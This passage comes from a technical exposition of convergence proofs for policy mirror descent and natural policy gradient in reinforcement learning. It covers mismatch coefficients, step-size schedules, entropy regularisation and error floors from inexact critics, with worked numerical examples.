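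- C* can be finite when C₁* is not. Let the optimal policy walk through the states 0, 1, 2, … one by one, and let ν equal d*. Then C* = 1, but c(i) = 1/((1−γ)γ^i) for this walk, so every term in the sum for C₁* is 1.

These differences can be large even in small problems. Suppose the start state has 1,000 actions, each leading to a different room, where the agent stays. Under any ν, some room has probability at most 1/1,000, so C₁ is at least 900 at γ = 0.9. C* is 1 if ν equals d*, but choosing that ν requires knowing which room is the right one. If ν is uniform over all 1,001 states, C* is also about 900, and CPI loses nearly all of its advantage. Scherrer's argument for C* is that a domain expert can often say roughly which states a good policy visits most.

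Scherrer also ran the algorithms on about 800 randomly generated problems with 50 to 200 states. The critic was a noisy projection onto a linear space whose dimension was a tenth of the number of states. API was the most variable method and had the worst average performance. PSDP∞ did best overall, and NSPI(30) came close to it. CPI in its original form was left out because it was too slow, taking several million iterations to stop on one problem with 100 states. With a line search for the step size, it converged in fewer than 20 iterations. The differences between the methods shrank as the transitions became more random, which fits the theory, since random transitions keep all the coefficients small.

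A version of API that takes steps of α = 0.1 but fits under the fixed distribution ν did only slightly worse on average than CPI with the same step size. On these problems, then, most of the improvement over API seems to come from the small steps and little from fitting on the states that the current policy visits. This may not carry over to large problems, because here ν was uniform over at most 200 states and so covered them all reasonably well. The comparison also gives every algorithm the same δ, which Scherrer warns may be unfair because CPI has to search among stochastic policies while API searches among deterministic ones.

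## Getting a linear rate when the critic is exact

Policy iteration converges linearly because it takes greedy steps, and conservative policy iteration loses that rate by taking small ones. Policy mirror descent (PMD) lies between the two. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) proves that PMD converges linearly if the step sizes grow geometrically. The derivation below follows that proof for exact action-values, with the signs changed because Xiao minimises costs.

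### The three-point inequality

Write Q_k(s,p) = Σ_a p(a)Q_k(s,a) for the value of drawing the first action in state s from p and following π_k afterwards, so that Q_k(s,π_k) = V_k(s). With a KL penalty, the update multiplies π_k(a|s) by exp(η_kQ_k(s,a))/Z(s). Taking logarithms and averaging over actions drawn from any distribution p gives

KL(p ‖ π_k) − KL(p ‖ π_{k+1}) = η_kQ_k(s,p) − log Z(s).

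For p = π_{k+1} the second divergence is zero. Subtracting that case from the general one removes Z(s):

η_k[Q_k(s,p) − Q_k(s,π_{k+1})] = KL(p ‖ π_k) − KL(p ‖ π_{k+1}) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k).

The usual name is the three-point inequality, because it involves the old policy, the new policy and an arbitrary p. For KL it is an equality. For other Bregman divergences, such as half the squared Euclidean distance, the left side is at most the right side, which is all the proof needs. (A Bregman divergence comes from a convex function, the mirror map, and measures how far that function lies above its tangent at the second argument.)

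In the earlier example with action-values of 3 and 1 and η = 0.5, the probabilities moved from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27. If p always takes the first action, the left side is 0.5 · (3 − 2.46) = 0.27, and the right side is 0.69 − 0.31 − 0.11 = 0.27.

The proof uses the inequality twice. With p = π_k, it becomes

η_k[Q_k(s,π_{k+1}) − Q_k(s,π_k)] ≥ 0.

The bracket, written G_k(s), is the one-step gain in state s. It is non-negative in every state, so by the performance difference lemma V_{k+1} ≥ V_k in every state, for any step size. PMD with an exact critic therefore has no upper limit on its step size, unlike ordinary gradient methods, which need a step below a limit set by the curvature of the objective.

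With p = π*, dropping the last divergence leaves

Q_k(s,π*) − Q_k(s,π_{k+1}) ≤ [KL(π* ‖ π_k) − KL(π* ‖ π_{k+1})]/η_k.

As measured by Q_k, the new policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most the amount the step reduces the distance to the optimal policy, divided by the step size.

### Where ϑ enters

Let Δ_k = V*(ρ) − V_k(ρ) be the value gap, and let

D_k = Σ_s d*(s) KL(π*(·|s) ‖ π_k(·|s))

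be the divergence to the optimal policy, weighted by the optimal policy's visits. Average the last inequality over d*, and split its left side into Q_k(s,π*) − Q_k(s,π_k) minus G_k(s).

By the performance difference lemma, the average of the first part under d* is exactly (1−γ)Δ_k. The average of G_k is harder. The lemma connects G_k to the improvement from π_k to π_{k+1}, but with the visits of the new policy as weights:

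Σ_s d_{k+1}(s)G_k(s) = (1−γ)(Δ_k − Δ_{k+1}).

The weights here have to change from d* to d_{k+1}. Since G_k is never negative, the change costs at most the largest ratio between the two distributions:

Σ_s d*(s)G_k(s) ≤ ϑ Σ_s d_{k+1}(s)G_k(s), where d*(s) ≤ ϑd_{k+1}(s) for all s.

This is the only place where ϑ enters. A large ϑ allows for the possibility that the step improved the policy mostly in states that the optimal policy visits often and the new policy hardly ever, in which case the value has barely risen. Putting the pieces together and dividing by 1−γ gives the recursion

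ϑ(Δ_{k+1} − Δ_k) + Δ_k ≤ (D_k − D_{k+1})/((1−γ)η_k).

### Growing steps and constant steps

If the right side were zero, the recursion would read Δ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − 1/ϑ)Δ_k and the proof would be finished. To deal with the divergences, divide by ϑ and collect the terms of each iteration:

Δ_{k+1} + D_{k+1}/((1−γ)η_kϑ) ≤ (1 − 1/ϑ)[Δ_k + D_k/((1−γ)η_k(ϑ−1))].

The two sides have almost the same form, but the denominators differ: η_kϑ on the left, η_k(ϑ−1) on the right. If the next step size satisfies

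η_{k+1} ≥ η_k · ϑ/(ϑ−1),

the left side is at least Δ_{k+1} + D_{k+1}/((1−γ)η_{k+1}(ϑ−1)), which is the bracket with k+1 in place of k. The bracket therefore shrinks by 1 − 1/ϑ at every iteration. If ϑ is at least 1/(1−γ), then (1−γ)(ϑ−1) ≥ γ, and the result is

Δ_k ≤ (1 − 1/ϑ)^k [Δ_0 + D_0/(γη_0)].

This argument does not imply that D_k shrinks. The policy may even move away from π* in states where the optimal action has a low value under the current Q_k. But the argument divides D_k by the growing step size, so this distance eventually has a negligible effect on the value.

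The rule can be satisfied without knowing the exact value of ϑ. Xiao's simpler schedule η_{k+1} = η_k/γ satisfies it whenever ϑ ≥ 1/(1−γ), because ϑ/(ϑ−1) is then at most 1/γ. At γ = 0.9, this schedule increases the step size by a factor of about 38,000 in 100 iterations, which can cause numerical overflow.

With a constant step the brackets no longer match, but the recursion can still be summed. The divergences cancel between neighbouring iterations, and because Δ_k never increases, the last gap is at most the average:

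Δ_k ≤ [ϑΔ_0 + D_0/((1−γ)η)]/(k+1).

Xiao replaces ϑΔ_0 with 1/(1−γ)² by measuring the gain from runs that start in d* instead of ρ. Such runs visit each state with at least 1−γ times its probability under d*, so the average of G_k under d* is at most V_{k+1}(d*) − V_k(d*), and these differences sum to at most 1/(1−γ). This argument bounds a sum but does not give a contraction, because it mixes the gaps from two start distributions. If the initial policy is uniform over |A| actions and η ≥ (1−γ)log|A|, the bound is 2/((1−γ)²(k+1)), which extends the tabular NPG result of Agarwal and colleagues to other divergences.

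Plain gradient ascent on the action probabilities, followed by projection back to valid probabilities, has a far worse constant. Xiao's bound for it is 128|S||A|/((1−γ)⁵k) times the square of the largest ratio d*(s)/ρ(s), where |S| is the number of states. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and a ratio of 1, the bound is 256 million divided by k. The gradient in state s is proportional to d_k(s), so the policy hardly changes in rarely visited states. PMD weights the penalty by the same d_k(s), so the two factors cancel. Xiao attributes the fast rates to this cancellation and finds that the choice between KL and Euclidean distance makes little difference.

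The contraction also holds when the policy is not stored as a table of action probabilities. In *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization*, Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini (2023) fit any parameterised function, including a neural network, to the sum of Q and the previous policy's scaled mirror-map gradient. They then project the result onto valid probabilities. The three-point inequality still applies because the projection is a convex problem, but it would not hold if they optimised directly over a non-convex class of policies.

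### The two definitions of ϑ

Papers use the symbol ϑ for two different numbers. One is the actual ratio at iteration k,

ϑ_k = max_s d*(s)/d_k(s),

which is at least 1, because both distributions sum to one, and equals 1 only if they coincide. The other is a bound on it that does not depend on the current policy:

ϑ_ρ = 1/(1−γ) · max_s d*(s)/ρ(s).

This upper bound follows from d_k(s) ≥ (1−γ)ρ(s), and it is at least 1/(1−γ). Since Δ_{k+1} − Δ_k is never positive, the recursion still holds if we replace the actual ratio with any upper bound on it.

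The actual ratio can be far smaller than ϑ_ρ. In the earlier problem with states x and y and γ = 0.9, always going right is optimal. If runs start in either state with probability 0.5, the optimal policy spends 0.95 of its discounted time in y, so ϑ_ρ = 1.9/0.1 = 19. A policy that picks its actions at random spends half its time in y, so its actual ratio is 1.9. Shrinking a quantity a hundredfold takes 86 iterations at a factor of 1 − 1/19 per iteration, but would take 7 at a factor of 1 − 1/1.9 if that ratio held throughout.

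The step size must grow faster to take advantage of a small actual ratio. If ϑ_k never exceeds 2, the rule requires doubling the step size at every iteration, and the factor is 0.5. If the step size is multiplied by only 1/γ at each iteration, the guaranteed factor is no better than γ, however small the ratio is.

If every run starts in x, then ρ(y) = 0 and ϑ_ρ is infinite. This is harmless for the exact tabular method because its update in each state does not involve ρ. The same policies therefore also satisfy the bound for a uniform ρ. The gap from another start distribution μ is at most max_s μ(s)/ρ(s) times the gap from the uniform ρ, and in this problem that factor is 2.

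In large problems, ϑ_ρ itself can make convergence slow. For a uniform ρ it can be as large as |S|/(1−γ), which is one million with 10,000 states and γ = 0.99. A hundredfold reduction could then take 4.6 million iterations, compared with 459 at a rate of γ.

The rate 1 − 1/ϑ_ρ equals γ exactly when ρ is a stationary distribution of the optimal policy, meaning that a run started from ρ under π* has distribution ρ at every step. Then d* = ρ, the largest ratio is 1 and ϑ_ρ = 1/(1−γ). The guarantee then covers only the states that the optimal policy keeps visiting. In the two-state problem, the stationary distribution puts all its weight on y, and a bound on the gap from y does not bound the gap from x.

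Some action-values can also be far from optimal even when Δ_k, the gap averaged over ρ, is small. *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* (2022) bounds their error using r, the largest value of the ratio P(s′|s,a)/ρ(s′). Every action-value is within γrΔ_k of its optimum, because Q*(s,a) − Q_k(s,a) is γ times the expected gap in the next state. For a uniform ρ, r can be as large as the number of states.

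*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that NPG also converges linearly under the ϑ step rule when the objective is total reward without discounting.

### A rate of γ in every state

As η_k tends to infinity, PMD becomes policy iteration and the right side of the recursion vanishes, leaving a factor of 1 − 1/ϑ. Policy iteration is known to contract by γ, so the mismatch coefficient in the rate must be an artifact of the proof, at least for very large steps.

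Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, removed it for PMD in general by avoiding the performance difference lemma. Monotone improvement implies Q_k(s,π_{k+1}) ≤ Q_{k+1}(s,π_{k+1}) = V_{k+1}(s). Therefore

V*(s) − V_{k+1}(s) ≤ [Q*(s,π*) − Q_k(s,π*)] + [Q_k(s,π*) − Q_k(s,π_{k+1})].

The first bracket is at most γ times the largest gap in any state, since the two action-values differ only from the next state onwards. For the second, replace π* by the greedy policy, which can only increase it, and apply the three-point inequality with p equal to that greedy policy. The bracket is then at most KL(greedy ‖ π_k)/η_k. If the step size is large enough to keep this below c_k in every state, the largest gap a(k) satisfies

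a(k+1) ≤ γa(k) + c_k.

With c_k = c_0γ^(2(k+1)), the solution is a(k) ≤ γ^k[a(0) + c_0/(1−γ)]. If c_k were a constant c instead, the gap would only be guaranteed to fall to c/(1−γ). So a bound can have an error floor even with an exact critic, if the steps stay a fixed distance short of greedy.

KL(greedy ‖ π_k) is −log of the probability that π_k gives to the greedy actions. If that probability is 0.001 in some state and c_k = 0.01, the step size must be about 690. If the greedy action is already likely everywhere, a small step is enough. The schedule η_0/γ^k grows at the same rate in both cases.

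Can any choice of step sizes do better than γ? Johnson and colleagues prove that none can in the early iterations. For every n they construct problems with 2n + 1 states and a starting policy such that

a(k) ≥ ½γ^k a(0) for all k < n,

whatever positive step sizes PMD uses. With 201 states and γ = 0.9, at least 0.26% of the initial gap remains after 50 iterations. The bound covers every algorithm that raises the probability of the greedy action at each iteration, which includes the plain policy gradient. It cannot hold for all k, because policy iteration finds the exact optimum after finitely many iterations and PMD with huge steps can follow it as closely as one likes.

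A second lower bound concerns step sizes. For γ > 0.2, there are problems with 2n + 1 states in which NPG can match the γ-rate, with a small fixed constant, only if its step size reaches KL(greedy ‖ π_k)/(2γ^k) at n different iterations, each time for a different state. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the step size must adapt to the current policy. The bound applies only to the exact rate γ with that constant, not to linear convergence in general. *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024) obtains a linear rate in every state, independent of ϑ, with step sizes that increase geometrically at fixed intervals.

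In *On Linear and Super-Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm*, Khodadadian and colleagues (2022) had earlier reached the γ-rate for NPG by bounding its distance from policy iteration. Their step size also depends on the current policy, but its formula divides by the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, so the step becomes very large when the two are nearly equal. The step size of Johnson and colleagues has no such term, because choosing an action that is nearly as good as the best one barely reduces the value.

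Bhandari and Russo (2021) instead used exact line search, which at each iteration picks the step size that raises the value most. The search may choose arbitrarily large steps, so it does at least as well as a policy iteration step. Their convergence factor, as Xiao reports it, is 1 − (1−γ)min_s ρ(s), or 0.999 for 100 equally likely start states and γ = 0.9. The argument gives no formula for the step size, and finding the best one requires evaluating many candidate policies.

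### Entropy regularisation

Adding a bonus for randomness to the objective gives a linear rate with a constant step size. The regularised value is

V_λ^π(ρ) = V^π(ρ) + λH^π(ρ),

where H^π is the expected discounted sum of the entropies −Σ_a π(a|s)log π(a|s) along a run, and λ > 0 sets the strength. Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, proved the tabular result through the contraction of a regularised Bellman operator. With suitable λ and η, their method takes about log(1/((1−γ)ε))/(1−γ) iterations to come within ε, or 460 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

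Log-linear policies show why a constant step is enough. The regression for NPG now has the target Q_λ(s,a) − λ log π_θ(a|s), where Q_λ includes the future bonuses. Up to a constant in each state, log π_θ(a|s) is θ·φ(s,a), so the centred features fit the second part exactly with weights −λθ. If u is the best fit to the first part, the update is

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + ηu.

Each iteration multiplies the old parameters by 1 − ηλ. In a problem with one state and two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the difference z between the two actions' parameters follows z ← (1−ηλ)z + η and converges linearly to 1/λ, whereas without the bonus (λ = 0) it would grow without bound.

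The limit is also where the bias comes from. At z = 1/λ the worse action keeps a probability of 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)), which is 0.12 for λ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9 this costs 1.19 in value. In general, the regularised optimum π_λ satisfies V^π_λ + λH^π_λ ≥ V* + λH^π*, and no policy's total entropy exceeds log|A|/(1−γ), so

V*(ρ) − V^π_λ(ρ) ≤ λ log|A|/(1−γ).

This bound is 3.47 in the example. For λ = 0.1 the bound is 0.69 while the actual loss is 0.0005, because the bound does not depend on how far apart the two actions are. Taking λ ≤ (1−γ)ε/log|A| guarantees a bias of at most ε. For ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this means λ can be at most 0.0043.

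In *Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, Cayci, He and Srikant (2021) proved a linear rate for log-linear policies with this bonus, up to the error of the fit. They assume features of length at most 1, regularity conditions on the features and on the concentrability coefficient, and a best parameter vector θ* of finite length, which is guaranteed when λ is large enough. Their theorem bounds the gap to the best regularised policy within the log-linear class. A bound on the distance to V* must also include the regularisation bias and the error from what the class cannot represent.

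Cayci and colleagues argue for regularisation on the grounds of exploration. Without it, linear rates for log-linear policies depend on a bounded relative condition number κ, and hence on a good distribution for starting the fitting runs. Such a distribution exists, but no explicit construction is known. For a variant of the algorithm that limits each fitted vector to length R and averages over iterations, they show instead that every action's probability stays bounded away from zero. The parameter vector is then a running average of vectors no longer than R/λ, so each probability is at least e^(−2R/λ)/|A|. This guarantee can be very weak. With R = 1, λ = 0.1 and two actions, the bound is about one in a billion, and reducing λ to reduce the bias makes it exponentially smaller.

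One can also shrink the bonus over time. Lan's *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* decreases λ and increases the step size so that their product stays constant. This removes the bias and gives a linear rate for the original problem, but the rate is γ^(k/2) instead of γ^k, which doubles the number of iterations.

### Faster than linear

The actual ratio ϑ_k can fall during a run. If it tends to 1, the factors 1 − 1/ϑ_k tend to zero. The gap then shrinks superlinearly, provided that the step sizes satisfy η_k ≥ η_{k−1}ϑ_k/(ϑ_{k+1}−1), which requires them to grow ever faster.

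ϑ_k tends to 1 only if the state visitation distribution of π_k approaches that of π*. The linear rate alone does not ensure this, because the proof bounds D_k only after dividing it by the growing step size. Xiao gives two sufficient conditions, both known from policy iteration. Either the state transition probabilities under π_k converge to those under π*, or the distance between them is at most a constant times Δ_k. The second condition is stronger and makes convergence locally quadratic. Khodadadian and colleagues proved superlinear convergence of NPG under a variant of this second condition.

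The effect is easy to see in a problem with one state, where there is no mismatch. With rewards 1 and 0, γ = 0.9, a uniform initial policy, η_0 = 1 and steps that grow by a factor of 1/γ, the steps add up to 16.8 after 10 iterations. The worse action then has probability e^(−16.8), and the gap is 0.0000005, while the linear bound with ϑ = 1/(1−γ) allows a gap of 2.0. This does not conflict with the lower bound of Johnson and colleagues, because their problems have enough states that the fast phase would start only after the first n iterations.

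### Convergence of the policy at constant steps

If two actions tie for best in some state, the values may converge while the policy keeps drifting among optimal policies. Li and Wei (2026) rule this out in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* for exact tabular PMD with any constant step size and a broad class of mirror maps. They first show that the policy converges if the sum of the value gaps over the run is finite. The 1/k bound doesn't guarantee this because the sum of 1/k is infinite, so they need a faster rate near the end.

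Let g be the smallest difference in optimal value between the best action and the best suboptimal action, over all states that have a suboptimal action. Once every state's value gap is below σ < g/2, the critic's value for any optimal action exceeds its value for any suboptimal action in the same state by at least g − 2σ. Under NPG, the odds of a suboptimal action against an optimal one then fall by at least a factor e^(−η(g−2σ)) per iteration. The value gap therefore eventually shrinks linearly even with a constant step size, at a rate that approaches e^(−ηg). A matching lower bound shows that it shrinks no faster.

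For η = 1 and g = 0.1, the factor is 0.905. The wait before this phase can be much longer than the phase itself. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the 1/k bound guarantees gaps below g/2 only after about 2,140 iterations. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu et al., 2024) proves a linear rate from the first iteration with constant step sizes, but Li and Wei note that the rate has no explicit formula in terms of the problem.

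The choice of mirror map has a large effect here, although it has little effect when steps grow. The table gives the final behaviour of the value gap, omitting constants and the small loss from σ.

| Mirror map | Value gap at a constant step |
|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean norm | zero after finitely many iterations |
| Negative entropy (NPG) | e^(−ηgk) |
| Fermi–Dirac entropy | between e^(−ηgk) and e^(−ηgk/2) |
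| Tsallis entropy, 0 < q < 1 | k^(−1/(1−q)) |
| Hellinger | k^(−2), or zero after finitely many iterations if no state has a unique best action |

The slope of the mirror map at probabilities 0 and 1 determines which of these cases applies. If it is finite at both ends, an action's probability can reach exactly zero. For example, with the Euclidean norm, one state, two actions, g = 0.1 and η = 1, each step moves 0.05 of probability to the better action, so a uniform policy becomes optimal after 10 iterations. At that point, NPG still gives the worse action a probability of 0.27, and that probability never reaches zero. For general problems with γ = 0.9 and the same g and η, the Euclidean version is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy within 5,240 iterations.

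Policy convergence matters when training continues after the first solution. Jia and Lan (2026) point out in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy with nearly optimal value can still be far from the optimal policy in divergence, with almost no probability on the best actions, which makes it a poor starting point for further learning. Their method puts a mirror descent step inside value iteration. With known transitions, it converges linearly and keeps the divergence to the optimal policy at order 1/(1−γ), and with a strongly convex regulariser the policy itself converges.

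### Finite horizons

A problem that ends after H steps has no discount factor, so the inequality d_k(s) ≥ (1−γ)ρ(s) is not available, and a policy may never visit a given state at a given step. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* obtains a similar lower bound by changing the objective in the proof. The process starts from ρ at a step chosen uniformly from 1 to H, so under any policy every state receives at least ρ(s)/H of the visits at every step.

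The recursion then has the same form as before, with 1/H in place of 1−γ. Since the coefficient ϑ is at least H, step sizes that grow by a factor of H/(H−1) satisfy the growth rule without knowledge of ϑ, and the best possible contraction factor is 1 − 1/H. Returning to the original objective multiplies the bound by H. Choosing the starting time step uniformly is safest in the worst case. Giving time step 1 more weight would reduce the factor of H, but some other time step would then have weight below 1/H and a larger mismatch.

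The best case occurs in a test problem with 15 states, 5 actions and H = 7. The transitions do not depend on the action and keep a uniform distribution uniform, so ϑ is exactly 7. The measured error stays below the bound. With known dynamics, however, backward induction finds the optimal policy in a single pass over the H steps, while the NPG bound requires at least on the order of H log(1/ε) iterations. The advantage of NPG is that its policy changes continuously with the action-values, unlike a greedy policy.

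## How critic error enters the recursion and becomes a floor

With an exact critic, the value gap Δ_k and the divergence D_k to the optimal policy satisfy

ϑ(Δ_{k+1} − Δ_k) + Δ_k ≤ (D_k − D_{k+1})/((1−γ)η_k),

and growing steps turn this into linear convergence with no floor. Now let the update use an estimate Q̂_k instead of Q_k. Most of the derivation survives, but it has to switch from Q̂_k back to Q_k at two points, and each switch adds an error term.

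### The terms A and B

The three-point inequality describes the update, and the update uses only Q̂_k. The inequality therefore holds with Q̂_k in place of Q_k, however large the error e_k(s,a) = Q̂_k(s,a) − Q_k(s,a) is. Setting p = π_k shows that the predicted gain

Ĝ_k(s) = Σ_a [π_{k+1}(a|s) − π_k(a|s)] Q̂_k(s,a)

is non-negative in every state. Setting p = π* and averaging over d* gives

Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π_k(a|s)] Q̂_k(s,a) − Σ_s d*(s)Ĝ_k(s) ≤ (D_k − D_{k+1})/η_k.

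The performance difference lemma converts such averages into values, but only for the true Q_k. In the first sum, replacing Q̂_k by Q_k changes the result by at most

B_k = |Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π_k(a|s)] e_k(s,a)|,

so the first sum is at least (1−γ)Δ_k − B_k.

The second sum needs the new policy's visits as weights before the lemma applies. Changing them costs a factor of ϑ, as in the exact case, and only then can Q_k replace Q̂_k:

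Σ_s d*(s)Ĝ_k(s) ≤ ϑ Σ_s d_{k+1}(s)Ĝ_k(s) ≤ ϑ[(1−γ)(Δ_k − Δ_{k+1}) + A_k],

A_k = |Σ_s d_{k+1}(s) Σ_a [π_{k+1}(a|s) − π_k(a|s)] e_k(s,a)|.

The letters A and B come from Arda and Eryilmaz. *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (Alfano and Rebeschini, 2022) splits the error the same way for log-linear policies and uses one bound, τ, for both parts.

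### The discounted floor

Let A and B be upper bounds on A_k and B_k at every iteration. Putting the two estimates together and dividing by 1−γ gives

ϑ(Δ_{k+1} − Δ_k) + Δ_k ≤ (D_k − D_{k+1})/((1−γ)η_k) + (ϑA + B)/(1−γ).

If the steps grow by at least ϑ/(ϑ−1) per iteration, the quantity a(k) = Δ_k + D_k/((1−γ)η_k(ϑ−1)) satisfies

a(k+1) ≤ (1 − 1/ϑ)a(k) + (ϑA + B)/((1−γ)ϑ).

This is the recursion a(k+1) ≤ αa(k) + b again. Since 1/(1−α) = ϑ, the ϑ in the denominator cancels and the error floor is

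(ϑA + B)/(1−γ).

The factor ϑ multiplies A but not B because only A requires a change of weights. A comes from measuring the progress of one step, which the performance difference lemma weights by how often the new policy visits each state, while the proof needs it weighted by d*. B comes from measuring the remaining gap, which the lemma already weights by d*.

The change of weights is valid only for a quantity that is never negative. The predicted gain meets this condition, but the true gain may be negative. The weights therefore have to be changed before the error is corrected, even though correcting the error under d* first would keep ϑ from multiplying A.

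A small example attains the factor ϑ. Suppose the optimal policy spends 0.9 of its discounted time in state u and 0.1 in state v, while the new policy spends 0.1 in u and 0.9 in v, so ϑ = 9. One update gains 0.09 in u and loses 0.01 in v. The critic predicts the gain in u correctly but predicts a gain just above zero in v. Weighted by the new policy's visits, the true gain is 0.009 − 0.009 = 0, so the small loss in v cancels the larger gain in u and the value does not change. The error A is 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009. Under d*, the predicted gain is 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081, which equals ϑA.

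An inexact critic also ends monotone improvement. Since the predicted gain is non-negative, the performance difference lemma gives

V_{k+1}(ρ) ≥ V_k(ρ) − A_k/(1−γ),

so one update can lower the value by up to A/(1−γ). Such losses cannot add up indefinitely, because the recursion shrinks the effect of each one by 1 − 1/ϑ per iteration.

### Errors bounded in every state and action

The simplest assumption is that no estimate is off by more than ε. The probabilities of two policies in a state differ by at most 2 in total, so A and B are both at most 2ε, and the floor becomes

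2(ϑ+1)ε/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.9, ϑ = 10 and ε = 0.01, the floor is 2.2, out of a maximum value of 10. A contributes 2.0 and B contributes 0.2. The rest of the bound starts at no more than 2/(1−γ) = 20 if the first step size is at least (1−γ)D_0/γ, which is 0.077 for a uniform initial policy over two actions. It then shrinks as 20·0.9^k and falls below 0.1 after about 51 iterations. From then on, critic error makes up almost all of the bound. Lowering the floor to 0.1 would require a critic accurate to 0.00045.

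Alfano and Rebeschini replace ϑ + 1 with 2ϑ, so the steps of their proof give a floor of 2ϑτ/(1−γ). The floor stated in their theorem is half as large, and the proof does not support that smaller value. In the example, τ = 0.02 and 2ϑτ/(1−γ) = 4.

The largest error can overstate the problem. Both A and B contain differences of probabilities, which sum to zero in each state, so any error common to all actions cancels. The floor therefore depends on the spread between the largest and smallest error. If the critic overestimates every action-value by between 5 and 5.01, the spread is 0.01 and the floor is 1.1, although ε is 5.01. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) states its assumption on the critic in terms of this spread, because adding a constant to all estimates leaves the policies unchanged.

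Policy iteration offers a check on the result. With ϑ = 1/(1−γ), the smallest value that the bound ϑ_ρ can take, the PMD floor is

2(2−γ)ε/(1−γ)²,

compared with 2ε/(1−γ)² for policy iteration with errors in Q. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 these are 2.2 and 2, and at γ = 0.99 they are 202 and 200. The small excess comes from counting the current step's error twice. The proof for policy iteration compares π* directly with the new policy. The proof for PMD compares each of them with π_k and allows an error of 2ε both times.

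The two guarantees differ more than these numbers suggest. Policy iteration's guarantee covers the worst state, while PMD's covers an average over ρ and gets worse as ϑ grows. With 100 states and ϑ = 1,000, the PMD floor is 200, far above the maximum of 10, even though the critic is no worse than before. But if the actual visitation ratio never exceeds 2, the floor is 0.6, well below policy iteration's.

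Johnson and colleagues extend their proof without ϑ to inexact critics, and the floor then matches that of policy iteration. Let a(k) now be the largest gap in any state. A step size that leaves the update within c_k of greedy, as measured by the critic, loses at most 2ε + c_k in the comparison with π*. The new policy may also be worse than the old one by 2ε/(1−γ), which counts from the next state onwards and so has a factor of γ. Altogether,

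a(k+1) ≤ γa(k) + 2ε/(1−γ) + c_k.

If c_k shrinks fast enough, the floor is 2ε/(1−γ)² in every state. The large multiple of ε for ϑ = 1,000 therefore comes from the proof and the step-size schedule, at least when the critic is accurate everywhere.

*On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) also avoids ϑ, for a method that needs less computation. The method keeps a running value estimate and applies one step of the new policy's Bellman operator to it, instead of evaluating each policy fully. If the errors in the action-values and in this step are each at most δ, the estimate ends within 3δ/(1−γ) of the optimal value, and the policy's value ends within 7δ/(1−γ)² of it. For γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, these bounds are 0.3 and 7.

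### Step sizes and the floor

Increasing the step size over iterations does not raise the floor, although larger steps amplify noise in stochastic gradient descent. For example, when stochastic gradient descent minimizes x²/2 with step size η and gradient noise ξ of variance σ², the update x ← (1−η)x − ηξ scales the noise by η, and the long-run variance of x is ησ²/(2−η). With σ = 1, this variance is about 0.05 for η = 0.1 and 1 for η = 1. The iterates diverge for η ≥ 2.

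In PMD the step size multiplies the whole estimate inside a maximisation over probabilities, so a very large step can at worst put all the probability on the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the true values of two actions are 5.00 and 5.01, and errors of 0.01 reverse their order. Each iteration multiplies the odds of the worse action by e^0.01 with η = 1 and by e^10 with η = 1,000, but the loss in that state cannot exceed 0.01 per decision in either case. In the recursion, η_k divides the divergences and does not appear in the error term.

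With a constant step size η, the divergences cancel when we sum the recursion over K iterations. The average gap satisfies

(1/K) Σ_{k=1}^{K} Δ_k ≤ [D_0/((1−γ)η) + (ϑ−1)Δ_0]/K + (ϑA + B)/(1−γ).

Constant steps reach the same floor at a rate of 1/K. For η = 1, two actions, Δ_0 = 10 and the other numbers as before, the first term falls below 0.1 after about 970 iterations, compared with 51 for growing steps. The guarantee applies to the average iterate, and hence to the best one or to one drawn at random. It applies to the last iterate only if the critic is exact, because with an inexact critic the last update can lower the value.

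The claim that the step size doesn't affect the floor needs two qualifications. First, the bound A ≤ 2ε allows for the policy changing completely in one update, which small steps prevent. With two actions, η = 0.01 and estimates at most 10 apart, no probability changes by more than 0.025, so A is at most 0.0005 instead of 0.02. The floor for the average iterate drops from 2.2 to 0.25, but the first term becomes about 780/K, which takes 7,800 iterations to reach 0.1.

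The other qualification is that independent random errors in the estimates partly average out, because the parameters of a log-linear policy are a weighted sum of all past estimates. With constant step sizes, 100 estimates have equal weight, and the noise in their average has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single estimate's. If the step size grows by a factor of 1/γ at each iteration, with γ = 0.9, the latest estimate always has about a tenth of the weight, and the standard deviation of the noise in the weighted average never falls below 23% of a single estimate's. The limit is 58% if the step size doubles at each iteration. The terms A and B bound the error at each iteration separately, so the theorems do not account for this averaging.

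Arda and Eryilmaz discuss this trade-off when they compare their method with an earlier one by Li, Wu and Lan. The earlier method takes many small steps, which average out the noise, so its critic only needs low bias. A method that takes fewer, larger steps needs a critic with low variance as well, so Arda and Eryilmaz move the averaging into the regression.

### Average rewards instead of discounted ones

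The derivation uses the discount factor in only two ways. It supplies the factor 1−γ in the performance difference lemma, and it guarantees that every policy visits each possible start state often enough. Arda and Eryilmaz (October 2026) work without discounting and state the recursion for any critic, whether a table, a linear function or something else. Their objective is the long-run average reward J^π. (They minimise costs, so the signs here are reversed.)

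Every action leads to the same long-run average if the agent follows π afterwards, so the action-value has to measure what happens on the way. Q^π(s,a) is now the expected total of the rewards minus J^π at each step, starting from s and a. The performance difference lemma becomes

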